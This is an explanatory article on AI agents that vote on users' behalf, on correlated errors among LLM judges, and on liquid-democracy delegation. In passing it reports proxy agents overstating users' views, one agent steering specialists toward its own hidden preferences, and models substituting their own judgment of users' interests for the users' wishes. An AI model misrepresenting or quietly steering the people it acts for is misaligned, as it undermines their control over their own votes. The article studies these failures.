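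The person already followed both pages in every pair, so neither choice was wrong. The researchers therefore compared the overall pattern of choices with a random pick from each pair. They measured how distinctive the choices were (less popular pages counted as more distinctive), how evenly they were spread across topics, and how much the personalities of the pages' typical followers varied. The table gives the change from the random picks in standard deviations.

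| Measure | Generic agent | Personalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness | −0.21 | −0.08 |
| Spread across topics | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| Variety of followers' personalities | +0.12 | −0.09 |

Personalization preserved more of the differences between people but narrowed each person's range. The agent tended to choose whatever seemed most typical of the person, and people don't always act typically. These effects are small, and the pages date from 2007 to 2012.

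A second experiment compared agents' choices with new choices people made themselves. Each of 348 people picked 10 to 15 items from lists of 150 films, books and podcasts. The personalized agents, which had a summary of each person's ChatGPT history, made choices 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the people's own. The agents' choices covered as wide a range of topics as the people's but were psychologically narrower by 0.18 standard deviations.

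Agents' choices could be more distinctive without being more accurate. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual choices from their agents. The main exception was agents that had seen the person's actual choices of the same kind, such as other films they had picked. Habermolt could therefore make its opinions more varied without making them more faithful, so a similarity score alone does not show how well agents represent their users.

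A narrower range would matter in votes on AI answers too. Suppose a user prefers the shorter answer in 70 of 100 comparisons and the longer one in the rest, depending on the question. An agent that has learned only that the user likes short answers might vote for the shorter one all 100 times. Its votes would match the user's preference 70% of the time, but a reward model trained on them would learn that short answers are always better.

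### Who corrects the agent

Habermolt's safeguard against all these errors is that users can correct their agents, but few do. Of the 91 people who had given opinions through agents hosted on the site, only 8 had revised one. Low and colleagues found no revised rankings, although the rankings decide the winner.

The researchers recorded only 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong with an opinion. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. Some users softened claims, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. The ban on hedging may well have caused such overstatements. Others added a position that the agent had left out, and one user complained of not understanding the opinion at all. About half the exchanges followed a one-off email that pointed users to the opinions most likely to be wrong,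 so the total doesn't show how often people would complain unprompted.

A correction usually updates the agent's memory and so affects its later opinions, but it doesn't change what the agent has already said in other discussions. Suppose the memory wrongly records that a user opposes open-source AI models, and the agent has joined 60 discussions on the subject. After correcting one opinion, the user still has 59 others to find and fix, along with the rankings.

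The amount of checking grows in the same way. An agent that joins five discussions a week will give 260 opinions a year, while the weekly emails will point the user to at most 52 of its actions. The agent is most useful to people who have no time to take part themselves, who are also the least likely to have time to check its work.

Correcting old opinions automatically would be difficult because the site can't distinguish a misrepresentation from a change of mind. A misrepresentation ought to be fixed everywhere, but an opinion the user has since changed may still be an accurate record of what they thought at the time. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which it was. They also propose dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each to the opinions it influenced, so that the site could find the opinions a correction affects.

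In an alignment process, users would need to check their agents' votes before training began. Habermolt recalculates the winner as soon as a user makes a change, but a developer that has already trained a model on a mistaken vote would probably have to retrain the model to undo the vote's effect.

### Satisfied users or absent ones

Corrections may have been rare because most users were happy with their agents, because they never looked, or because they saw a mistake and didn't think it worth fixing. Low and Duys suspect that low stakes are part of the reason, since people have little cause to check an agent when the discussion won't change anything. Users might watch their agents more closely if the votes shaped a widely used AI model, although each user's vote would still have a tiny effect.

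Records of who opened the emails and visited the review page would show which users looked, and would be more useful than asking users whether they are satisfied. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in Britain helped build agents to represent them on home energy use. The participants corrected the agents' descriptions of them and tested the agents' answers. Ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But when Fell put new questions to both people and agents, some agents took the same side as their person every time and others almost never did. The agents also gave more uniform answers than the people and never chose a neutral option. Participants couldn't have noticed the uniformity, because each saw only one agent.

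Having users approve each opinion would have a similar weakness. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in data analysis to work with an AI agent that, unknown to them, had a randomly assigned preference on each decision. The specialists went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, yet more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A Habermolt user who reads a fluent opinion and clicks "approve" may likewise be adopting the agent's view.

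Habermolt could run a better test by paying a random sample of the 83 users who never revised an opinion to rank the statements in a discussion before seeing their agent's ranking. Researchers could then compare each person's ranking with those of their own agent, an agent that represents someone else, and an agent with an empty memory. Having some people rank the statements again a week later would show how consistent they are.

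The lack of corrections would be reassuring if people's own agents matched their first rankings about as closely as their second rankings did, and clearly more closely than the other two agents did. If the agent with the empty memory did just as well as people's own agents, the interviews would have added nothing to the vote, even if the users were satisfied.

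## Nine AI judges that carried the information of two

The agents on Habermolt expressed similar opinions, but similar wording doesn't show that their votes tend to be wrong on the same questions. To test that, researchers need several models to vote on a shared set of questions with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven families, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges with no information about any user, so the results suggest what proxies would have in common before they learned anything about their users.

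### The same mistakes on the same questions

In two of Kohli's three language datasets, MNLI and SNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. For each item in these three datasets, 100 people had already given answers, and Kohli treated the most common answer as correct. A fourth test, RewardBench, is closer to a preference vote because the judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. The correct choice comes from the benchmark. The judges voted on 1,000 items from each of the four.

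Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong, then correlated these records for every pair of judges. A correlation of 0 means one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 means both fail on exactly the same items. On MNLI the average was 0.391, so the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. The table compares the panel's majority with its best member, and with a simulation in which judges kept their own error patterns but voted independently.

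| Test | Panel majority | Best single judge | If independent | Effective number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the panel fell 22 points short of what independent voting would have achieved. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if they had been independent. When the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1% of the time instead of the expected 0.02%. Because some items are hard for every judge, the simulation allowed for three levels of difficulty, but this explained only 6.8% of the gap. Ten levels explained 13.5%.

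Comparing the panel with its best judge slightly understates the benefit of voting, because nobody would know in advance which judge was best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so voting improved on the typical judge.

Some of the "mistakes" may also have been reasonable minority opinions. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, an average of 35% of the human annotators had chosen the panel's answer. But the panel's effective number of votes was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed. People share mistakes too, though less often. Kohli drew labels from the human totals for each item and estimated that ten human votes were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones.

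In preference votes, the items that divide people matter most. Matching the human split would have required changing about 35% of the panel's votes on the most divisive third of MNLI items, compared with 19% on the least divisive third. Nine votes can't match every split exactly, but the judges also tended to settle on one answer where people were divided.

### How correlation shrinks the number of votes

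The effective number of votes comes from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish used for surveys. In *Odds Law*, Aksu (2026) derives the formula for groups of AI agents from how much the vote share varies.

Suppose there are n votes, each with the same variance v, and any two have a correlation of r. The variance of their total is the sum of the n individual variances, nv, plus a contribution of rv for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the vote share:

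v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m independent votes, the variance of the share would be v/m. The two are equal when

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For Kohli's judges, m is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. For 1,000 voters with the same correlation, it is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.391), or about 2.6. m can't exceed 1/r, which is also about 2.6 here, however many voters join. Most of the benefit comes from the first few voters. Five of Kohli's judges were worth an average of 1.96 votes.

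Correlation between voters makes the vote share vary much more. If 1,000 independent voters were each right on 60% of questions, the share of correct votes would have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points from one question to the next. At a correlation of 0.391, the standard deviation would be 31 points.

This calculation treats the 1,000 voters as 1,000 different models. If the users were instead split equally among Kohli's nine models, and every copy of a model voted the same way, their 1,000 votes would carry no more information than the nine judges' votes, which is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes.

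### What the effective number leaves out

The effective number measures how much the vote share varies, not how often the majority is right. Aksu shows that in a very large group, the majority is wrong on exactly the questions where a shared cause makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

Suppose two groups have members who are right 75% of the time on average. In the first, each member has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 60% chance on the rest. In the second, the chance is 82.5% on four-fifths of the questions and 45% on the rest. The correlation between members' errors is 0.12 in both, so neither group can be worth more than about eight independent votes, however large it is. Yet if both groups are large, the first group's majority vote would be right almost every time, while the second's would be wrong on a fifth of the questions.

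The effective number can rise as a group becomes less reliable. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, kept ten judges' votes fixed and reversed the correct answers on up to 20% of the items. To imitate a mistake shared by some of the judges, they chose items where the reversal almost always made the majority wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. An organiser who monitored only the effective number would have thought the panel was improving.

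In a preference vote, a proxy makes an error when its vote differs from its user's own. If 95% of users prefer one answer, their proxies should mostly vote alike, and that agreement does no harm. The relevant figure is the correlation between proxies' errors. Kohli measured errors against a single correct answer for everyone, so 0.391 can't be applied directly to proxies.

### Why better counting barely helped

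Kohli also tried to improve the result without changing the judges. The simplest method weighted each judge by its accuracy against human labels. On MNLI this raised the panel's score by only 0.2 points. The judges' accuracy ranged from 64% to 72%, so there was little to gain from favoring the better ones.

A second method, Dawid–Skene, needs no human labels. It estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement among judges, so it overestimates the reliability of judges who make the same mistakes. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. Its best result was on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

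A third method weighted the judges so that correlated mistakes would cancel out. It closed about a fifth of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI. Removing judges sometimes worked better than reweighting them. Removing Gemini, whose mistakes often matched those of Claude and GPT-4o, raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points.

No method that only reweights votes can find the right answer when all nine judges are wrong. On another 229 MNLI items, the majority was wrong but at least one judge was right. Recovering those answers would require knowing which judge to trust on each item, which is hard to tell from the votes.

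Changing the threshold for approval can help more. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on whether factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and other answers were correct. They then chose how many approvals to require based on whether accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a correct one. This reduced the average loss, on their scale, from 60.25 under majority voting to 52.50. Also accounting for correlations between the models' errors reduced it only slightly further, to 50.77.

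An alignment process could likewise require a supermajority for a principle that would do serious harm if mistaken. But the principle will still pass if nearly all the proxies share the mistake.

### Different companies, similar mistakes

Spreading proxies across several companies' models helps less than it might seem. The two pairs of Kohli's judges from the same company had error correlations of about 0.44, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93.

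Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in over 350 models. On multiple-choice questions answered by 71 of them, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

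Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would have got at least one. Likewise, if one model misjudges a user's preferences, other companies' models may misjudge them too.

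Newer models are more accurate but share more of the mistakes they still make. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three failed together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With three Gemini models added, the six judges were equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human preferences about safety, the first three models averaged only 71% accuracy, with an error correlation of 0.60.

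Adding weaker models can make a panel more independent. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to the six stronger ones, the effective number doubled to 3.8 on RewardBench. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. For questions of fact, a few accurate judges may therefore be better than a more varied panel. In a preference vote, though, accuracy on facts doesn't help a model vote as its user would.

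Asking the same model several times is of little use. Li and Hai found that repeated votes from one model were nearly identical, so a majority of three was hardly better than a single vote. Different families of models were less alike, but in Li and Hai's mathematical model their errors still limit what a vote can achieve. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation is around the average they measured between families of open models, even an infinitely large majority is wrong about 14% of the time. (They estimate the correlation between the underlying judgments instead of the yes-or-no votes, so their figures are not directly comparable with Kohli's.)

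### When proxies fall back on the same default

A hypothetical example shows how a shared bias could change the result of a preference vote. Suppose 60% of users prefer A and 40% prefer B, and all their proxies run on one provider's model. A share h of the proxies, spread evenly among users, cast the model's default vote. The rest vote as their users would.

If the default is B, only the proxies that don't use it can vote for A, so measured support for A is 0.6(1 − h). B wins when h exceeds one sixth, because support for A is then below one half. If the default is A, every proxy that uses it votes for A, so measured support for A is 0.6(1 − h) + h, or 0.6 + 0.4h. The table also shows the results if the same proxies voted at random instead.

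| Share of proxies affected | Support for A if the default is B | Support for A if the default is A | Support for A if they vote at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 54% | 64% | 59% |
| 25% | 45% | 70% | 57.5% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% | 55% |

Random votes shrink A's lead but never reverse it. A shared default of voting for B can reverse it even if most proxies are faithful, and the closer the vote, the fewer defaulting proxies are needed. If 55% of users preferred A, B would win once about one proxy in eleven used the default.

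Even when the winner stays the same, the error distorts a reward model's scores. If a quarter of proxies default to A, A's lead under the Bradley–Terry formula rises from 0.41 to 0.85.

Adding voters doesn't correct either error, because the vote share converges on the wrong figure. If a quarter of proxies default to B, B wins 63% of the time with 11 voters, 84% with 101 and 99.9% with 1,001.

The effective number of votes is a poor indicator of this. Suppose the same quarter of proxies use the default, which is A on half the questions and B on the rest, while 60% of users always prefer A. Across questions, the correlation between two proxies' votes would be only 0.064, so a large group would be worth about 16 independent votes. That is far better than Kohli's 2.6, yet B would win on half the questions.

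A developer could detect the problem by asking some users to vote for themselves. If the developer knew that a quarter of proxies default to B, it could divide the measured 45% by 0.75 to recover the true 60%. But that share is likely to vary with the question and the type of user, so the developer would need human votes on many kinds of questions. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted answers to find mistakes that judges share.

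With several providers, the result would also depend on each provider's share of the vote and on whether their defaults agreed, which they often might. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models and two Anthropic models for their own votes on 20 statements about contested policies such as immigration and universal healthcare. All four models voted the same way on 16 statements.

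### How much personal information could help

The main reason to expect proxies to do better than Kohli's judges is that those judges knew nothing about any user. A proxy that has learned its user's views could depart from the default whenever the user would, and proxies for different users would do so for different reasons.

Fulay and colleagues' experiment offers some support. The four models predicted the votes of 100 invented Americans from written profiles, and on contested policies their predictions matched the default for 57% to 65% of the voters. The figure was only 19% for Republicans, so the profiles clearly changed the predictions. But GPT-4o wrote the profiles, and there were no real votes to check the predictions against, so the models may simply have voted as they expected Republicans to vote.

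When the models were asked to judge each voter's long-term interests instead of predicting the vote, their answers still matched the default for 72% to 83% of voters, and for 62% of Republicans. A provider that designed its proxies to do what is best for users could therefore make the proxies' votes more alike.

Giving a model different roles can make its errors less similar, though not reliably. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), one model checked facts as a sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert. The correlation between the sceptic's errors and the advocate's ranged from 0.29 on one dataset to 0.98 on another. The correlation between the advocate's errors and the expert's never fell below 0.67.

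Studies of real people are less encouraging. Peng and colleagues' digital twins stayed close to the model's default answers, and their answers varied less than those of the people they represented on 154 of 164 outcomes. The twins also shared a bias in favour of technology, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive than those people did. That bias could affect votes on how AI should behave.

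Personal information may also split one large bloc into several smaller ones without making each proxy individual. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the characteristics and values of 14,000 Europeans and had them answer 15 survey questions as those people. Those details explained 19% of the variation in the people's own answers, but produced variation equal to 47% of the human total in one model's answers and 62% in the other's. Proxies for two people with the same profile would usually vote alike, even though the people themselves often disagree. Asking the models repeatedly produced only 12% as much variation as there is among people with the same profile. Each model also had its own bias, which the profiles did not remove.

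*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) examined what twins miss by comparing each person's answers with the average human answer to each question. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in these differences persisted, so most of it was not noise. Nearly all of this stable part was specific to the question, such as liking jazz or disliking cilantro more than most people do. Twins recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58%.

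On questions about whether people supported particular policies, however, the twins recovered about a quarter of the question-specific part, compared with less than 1% on other questions. Preference votes on AI principles may resemble these questions, so proxies could do better on them than the overall figure suggests. Choices between two chatbot answers may depend more on tastes that aren't in a profile.

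More varied proxies aren't necessarily more faithful. In one of Ahn and colleagues' comparisons, fine-tuning a model on people's earlier answers raised the spread of its predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the model then recovered less than half as much of the question-specific part as before. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) found that further training meant to improve personas didn't make a population of agents as varied as intended. A provider could also add randomness to its proxies, which would lower the correlation between their errors and raise the effective number of votes without helping any user.

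These studies measure how varied and accurate the twins are, but not how closely one twin's errors follow another's. Researchers could measure this with Peng and colleagues' public data by recording each twin's errors on the questions its human answered and correlating them with other twins' errors. They could then repeat the calculation for twins with no personal data. If personal information lowered the correlation from 0.391 to 0.05, 1,000 proxies would carry as much information as about 20 independent votes instead of 2.6. Researchers would still have to check the average error on each question separately, since a bias the twins share can change the result even when the correlation is low.

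## Two experiments in which delegating votes made groups less accurate

Proxies that share a model can make the same mistakes without their users intending it. People can also deliberately give up the independence of their votes by delegating them to someone better informed. Liquid democracy lets them do this on every question, and its supporters expect this to improve decisions. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, tested that expectation in two experiments in which one option was always correct. They compared delegation with universal voting, where everyone votes, and with abstention, where people can choose not to vote. Participants delegated so often that their groups tended to be slightly less accurate than if everyone had voted.

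### How a group can beat a better-informed delegate

If nine people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 73% of the time, by the logic of Condorcet's jury theorem. If all nine instead give their votes to an outsider who is right 70% of the time, the group's accuracy falls to 70%, even though the outsider is more accurate than each of them. This is because no independent votes remain to outweigh the outsider's mistakes.

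A little delegation can still help, for example when one of the nine is right 70% of the time and the other eight are right 60% of the time.

| Votes delegated to the best-informed member | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7% |
| 1 | 75.9% |
| 2 | 74.1% |
| 3 | 71.6% |
| 4 or more | 70.0% |

For independent voters, the ideal weight of a vote is proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. This gives 0.85 for the best-informed member and 0.41 for each of the others, so the best-informed member should have about two votes to each other member's one, which a single delegation achieves. Four delegations give that member five of the nine votes, so the other votes can't change the result.

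A group can be more accurate when everyone votes than when some members delegate to an expert, even if the expert is the most accurate member. Suppose the expert in a group of three is right 70% of the time and the other two are each right 65% of the time. If either of the two delegates to the expert, the expert has two votes and always wins. This changes the result only when the other two would have agreed with each other and outvoted the expert. The chance that both are right and the expert is wrong is 0.65 × 0.65 × 0.3, or 0.127. The chance of the reverse is 0.35 × 0.35 × 0.7, or 0.086. So when the two outvote the expert, they are right about 60% of the time.

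Delegation works best when the people who delegate know almost nothing. Mooers and colleagues prove that if some members are only about as accurate as a coin toss, and everyone knows who the experts are, some level of delegation always beats universal voting in a group of limited size. However, the gains in their examples are only about 1% to 3%, and larger gains require experts who know far more than anyone else. The possible gains also shrink as the group grows, because universal voting becomes very accurate by itself.

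### Choosing a box with stated odds

The first experiment involved 300 participants, mostly undergraduates at Columbia University and Barnard College. They voted on whether a prize was in a green box or a purple box. Each person saw a message suggesting a color, along with the probability that it was correct. That probability was always 70% for experts and a random figure between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Groups had either 5 members with 1 expert or 15 members with 3 experts. Experts had to vote. In some sessions, the others could delegate to a randomly chosen expert instead of voting, and in other sessions they could abstain.

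In the groups of five, the best strategy was to delegate only if the message was less than 54.3% accurate, which would happen about a fifth of the time. In one version of the experiment, with half the participants, the participants' average cut-off was 60.4%, which implies delegating about half the time. In groups of 15, the average cut-off was 61.4%, compared with an ideal of 53.2%. Overall, people delegated at two to three times the theoretically optimal rate, but abstained about as often as they should have.

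Even people with good information delegated their votes. In groups of five, those whose messages were at least 65% accurate delegated 15% of the time in one version of the experiment and 60% in the other. When they could abstain instead of delegating, they abstained 5% and 13% of the time, respectively.

Delegation produced fewer correct decisions than universal voting in three of four comparisons, one for each group size in each version. Abstention did at least as well as universal voting in all four. None of these differences was statistically significant, partly because the rules usually led to the same decision. Bad luck also contributed to delegation's poor result in one set of five-person groups, where the experts' messages were right only 66.7% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the others' messages.

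For a clearer comparison, the researchers simulated the experiment 100,000 times by resampling participants' recorded choices, then looked only at decisions on which two rules disagreed. In the groups of five, delegation and universal voting disagreed on 23.4% of decisions. In the most common simulated result, universal voting was right in 58% of these and delegation in 42%, a difference of under four percentage points across all decisions.

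### Judging which way dots move

Outside a laboratory, people rarely know the exact probability that they or an expert will be right. The second experiment therefore used a visual task, with 550 people recruited online. Each person watched 300 moving dots for one second. Most dots moved randomly, but 5% moved together to the left or right (3% in the largest groups, which had 125 members). Participants said which direction they had seen, then chose whether to vote on the group's answer or delegate. In other groups, people chose between voting and abstaining.

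The experts were the 20% of each group who had done best on the previous 40 tasks. Participants knew this rule and had seen their own scores from a training stage, but didn't know how accurate the experts were. On the easier task, experts were right 63% of the time and everyone else 58%, so there was little to gain from giving experts many extra votes.

People delegated more than twice as often as they abstained in groups of five, and 60% more often in groups of 15. The researchers could not calculate an ideal rate because they did not know what each person believed about their own and others' accuracy.

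Under all three rules, groups of five were right about 65% of the time and groups of 125 were right 90% to 95% of the time. The table shows how often universal voting did better in simulations of both experiments, counting only decisions on which the rules disagreed. The figures for the boxes come from the version with average cut-offs of 60.4% and 61.4%.

| Task and group size | Simulations in which universal voting beat delegation | Simulations in which universal voting beat abstention |
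|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 5 people | 85% | 48% |
| Boxes, 15 people | 67% | 26% |
| Dots, 5 people | 87% | 58% |
| Dots, 15 people | 97% | 69% |
| Dots, 125 people | 95% | 48% |

These percentages show how consistently delegation did worse, not by how much. In groups of five judging dots, the two rules disagreed on about a quarter of decisions. In those decisions, the most common result was that universal voting was right 54% of the time and delegation 46%, so the overall difference was about two percentage points.

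### Why people delegated too much

The most likely explanation is that people compared themselves with an expert and forgot about the rest of the group. Someone with a 55% message who sees that an expert has a 70% message would be right to delegate if only the two of them were involved. In a larger group, the mistake is to overlook how many others are delegating and how much independent information the group loses as a result. Stating the probabilities may encourage this mistake by drawing attention to the gap between the two people.

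If people ignore the group, its size should not affect how often they delegate, and the data were consistent with this. After each round of the box experiment, people also learned how many others had delegated. They should have delegated less when many others had delegated, but the researchers found no convincing evidence that they did. That result also counts against the idea that people delegated because they thought too many uninformed members were voting.

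Some people may see abstaining as shirking and delegating as responsible. That could explain why they prefer to delegate, but they would then also abstain too rarely, and in the box experiment people abstained about as often as they should have.

In the dots experiment, people also overestimated the experts, believing they had been right about 71% of the time on the easier task when the true figure was 63%. On average, people estimated their own accuracy nearly perfectly. The best scorers in any one round were right about 74% of the time, but some had been lucky and did worse later. People apparently expected the experts to repeat their best performance. Those who rated the experts more highly delegated or abstained more, but these beliefs did not explain why delegation was more common than abstention.

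Choosing better delegates would not necessarily solve the problem. Mooers and colleagues describe an experiment by Berinsky and colleagues in which group members who knew each other answered general-knowledge questions. Less competent members tended to delegate to more competent ones, but the small study did not find that delegation produced significantly more correct answers than universal voting.

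Over-delegation is not inevitable, either. In 18 blockchain-based organisations that used liquid democracy between 2021 and 2023, members delegated only about 17% of voting power, according to a16z crypto's *What happens when anyone can be your representative?* But this may reflect inattention rather than good judgement. Participants in the experiments had to make a choice every time, whereas many members may never have got round to choosing a delegate. If an AI assistant voted unless its user objected, users who paid no attention would be delegating their votes to it.

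### When silence is better than a delegated vote

Uninformed people can avoid adding a guess to the count by either delegating or abstaining. Delegating gives their votes to an expert, while abstaining increases the influence of everyone who still votes. Suppose a group has one member who is right 70% of the time, four who are right 60% of the time, and four who can only guess. If everyone votes, the group is right 66.2% of the time. If the four guessers delegate to the best-informed member, that member decides alone, and the group is right 70.0% of the time. If the guessers abstain, the group is right 71.7% of the time, because the other four voters can still outvote the best-informed member.

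Abstaining isn't always better than delegating. In the box experiment's groups of five, the best possible use of delegation would have made the group right 73.1% of the time, compared with 72.4% for abstention and 71.7% for universal voting. In groups of 15, abstention did best at 84.9%, compared with 84.3% for delegation and 83.2% for universal voting. In some groups, any amount of abstention makes decisions worse, while the right amount of delegation would improve them.

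Abstention leaves more room for error, though. In groups of 15, the range of cut-offs that improved on universal voting was twice as wide for abstention as for delegation. The largest possible loss from delegating too much was more than six times the largest possible gain from delegation.

A group could allow both delegating and staying silent. *Information aggregation with delegation of votes* (2023) studies such a system and describes a setting in which delegation makes it easier for voters to coordinate, which might improve experimental results. In the example above, the group would be right 71.9% of the time if one guesser delegated and the other three stayed silent. But four people who cannot talk to one another may struggle to arrange this, and it is only 0.2 percentage points better than all four staying silent.

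### How far this applies to AI proxies

A proxy that casts its model's default vote is much like an expert with many delegated votes. On a factual question, each user may have a good reason to rely on it, since someone who is right 60% of the time gains by copying a model that is right 90% of the time. But if 101 such people vote independently, their majority is right 98% of the time, so the group loses accuracy if most of them copy the model. Real people share some of their mistakes, so the loss would probably be smaller, and copying a very accurate model could even help the group.

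The experiments suggest that users might delegate too many of these votes even if they knew exactly how accurate the model was. They would naturally ask whether the model is more accurate than they are, but the group's result also depends on how many other people delegate to it. Having a proxy might also give users less reason to learn about a question. In a three-person model that Mooers and colleagues use, members can pay for better information. At some prices, they will pay if their only alternative is to abstain, but not if they can delegate to an expert.

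The argument for abstaining is much weaker when people vote on what they want rather than on a factual question. Abstaining then removes their preferences instead of their guesses, and the result shifts towards those who vote. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users prefer A and 400 prefer B, but only 30% of A's supporters vote, compared with 60% of B's. A loses by 180 votes to 240. The table shows what happens if the other 580 users vote through proxies.

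| How the absent users' votes are cast | Support for A |
|---|---|
| They abstain | 42.9% |
| Each has a proxy that votes correctly 70% of the time | 52.2% |
| All their proxies default to B | 18.0% |
| All their proxies default to A | 76.0% |
| (Everyone's true preference) | 60.0% |

Proxies with some information about their users restore the correct winner here, even though they misrepresent 174 people. Accuracy just above 61.5% is enough if it is the same for both sides, but the models in the Brazilian study were more accurate for one side than the other.

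A shared delegate can't add this kind of information, because it casts every absent user's vote the same way. Delegating a preference vote makes sense only if the delegate wants what the voter wants. Mooers and colleagues illustrate this with an expert and two other people, each of whom is equally likely to share the expert's aims or to want the opposite. In one stable outcome, each of them delegates to the expert if they share the expert's aims and votes if they don't. Compared with a similar outcome under a rule that allows abstention instead, the option to delegate helps a person who agrees with the expert and hurts a person who disagrees. The two rules are equally good for someone who doesn't yet know whether they will agree with the expert.

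A proxy should therefore be able to abstain on a factual question when it has only the model's default answer. The organiser could ask the model directly and count its answer once, instead of receiving it from thousands of users. When a proxy doesn't know what its user prefers, it should ask. If the user doesn't reply, the proxy can abstain rather than guess, but the organiser would still have to check whether proxies abstain more often for some groups than for others.

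## Votes that piled up on a few delegates, from the Pirate Party to blockchain groups

In the laboratory experiments, the researchers decided who counted as an expert, but in real organisations people pick their own delegates, and many pick the same few. This happened in the German Pirate Party, which in May 2010 adopted LiquidFeedback, an online platform where members could propose policies and vote on them. Members could delegate their votes on one issue, on a subject area or on everything, and could take them back at any time. Delegates could pass the votes they received on to someone else. Martin Haase, a linguistics professor, received so many delegations that the news magazine *Der Spiegel* likened his vote to a decree.

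### How often the most powerful delegates decided

Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) studied the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013 in *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*. The records covered 6,517 proposals and about 499,000 votes. Of the 13,836 users, only 38 ever held more than 100 delegations. A hundred delegations represented less than 1% of users, but most users didn't vote on most proposals. The average proposal drew about 77 votes, so a delegate with 100 extra votes would have been hard to outvote. Over the three years, delegations also became more unequal, and it became rarer for two members to delegate to each other.

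Before one person delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals both had voted on, compared with 51% for two random users. Members therefore don't seem to have chosen delegates mainly for shared views, and a delegated vote was a weak guide to how the person who delegated it would have voted.

Kling and colleagues measured influence in two ways. A delegate had potential power over a result if the votes they held were enough to decide it, and exercised power if the result would have been different without those votes. On average, exercised power was about a third of potential power. Subtracting all the delegated votes would have reversed 15.1% of results.

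The powerful delegates changed few results because they usually voted with the majority. Kling and colleagues attribute this to members' choice of delegates, public voting, and the risk of losing delegations overnight. They also suspect social pressure played a part. A proposal typically needed two-thirds support, so a "no" from someone with many votes could defeat it, and delegates may not have wanted the blame. But they warn that power left unused in one period may be used in another.

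They also describe the delegates as a stabilising influence. As members gained experience, the share of proposals they approved when voting for themselves fell from about 80% to below 50%. Including the votes that delegates cast for them, approval levelled off at about 70%, just above the usual threshold. The delegates kept proposals passing, but some of those proposals might have failed if the most experienced members had decided alone.

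### A guarantee that delegation can't give

Votes on a party program have no correct answer, so the Pirate Party's records can't show whether delegation made decisions better or worse. In *Liquid Democracy*, Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia studied a model in which one of two options is correct and asked whether any delegation rule would reliably do at least as well as direct voting.

Kahng and colleagues prove that no local delegation rule, meaning one that uses only information about each voter's own contacts, can meet two requirements at once. The rule must make the group more likely to be right in at least some cases, and any loss of accuracy must be negligible in every sufficiently large group. They prove this under an assumption that favors delegation, which is that voters can delegate only to people who are better informed than they are.

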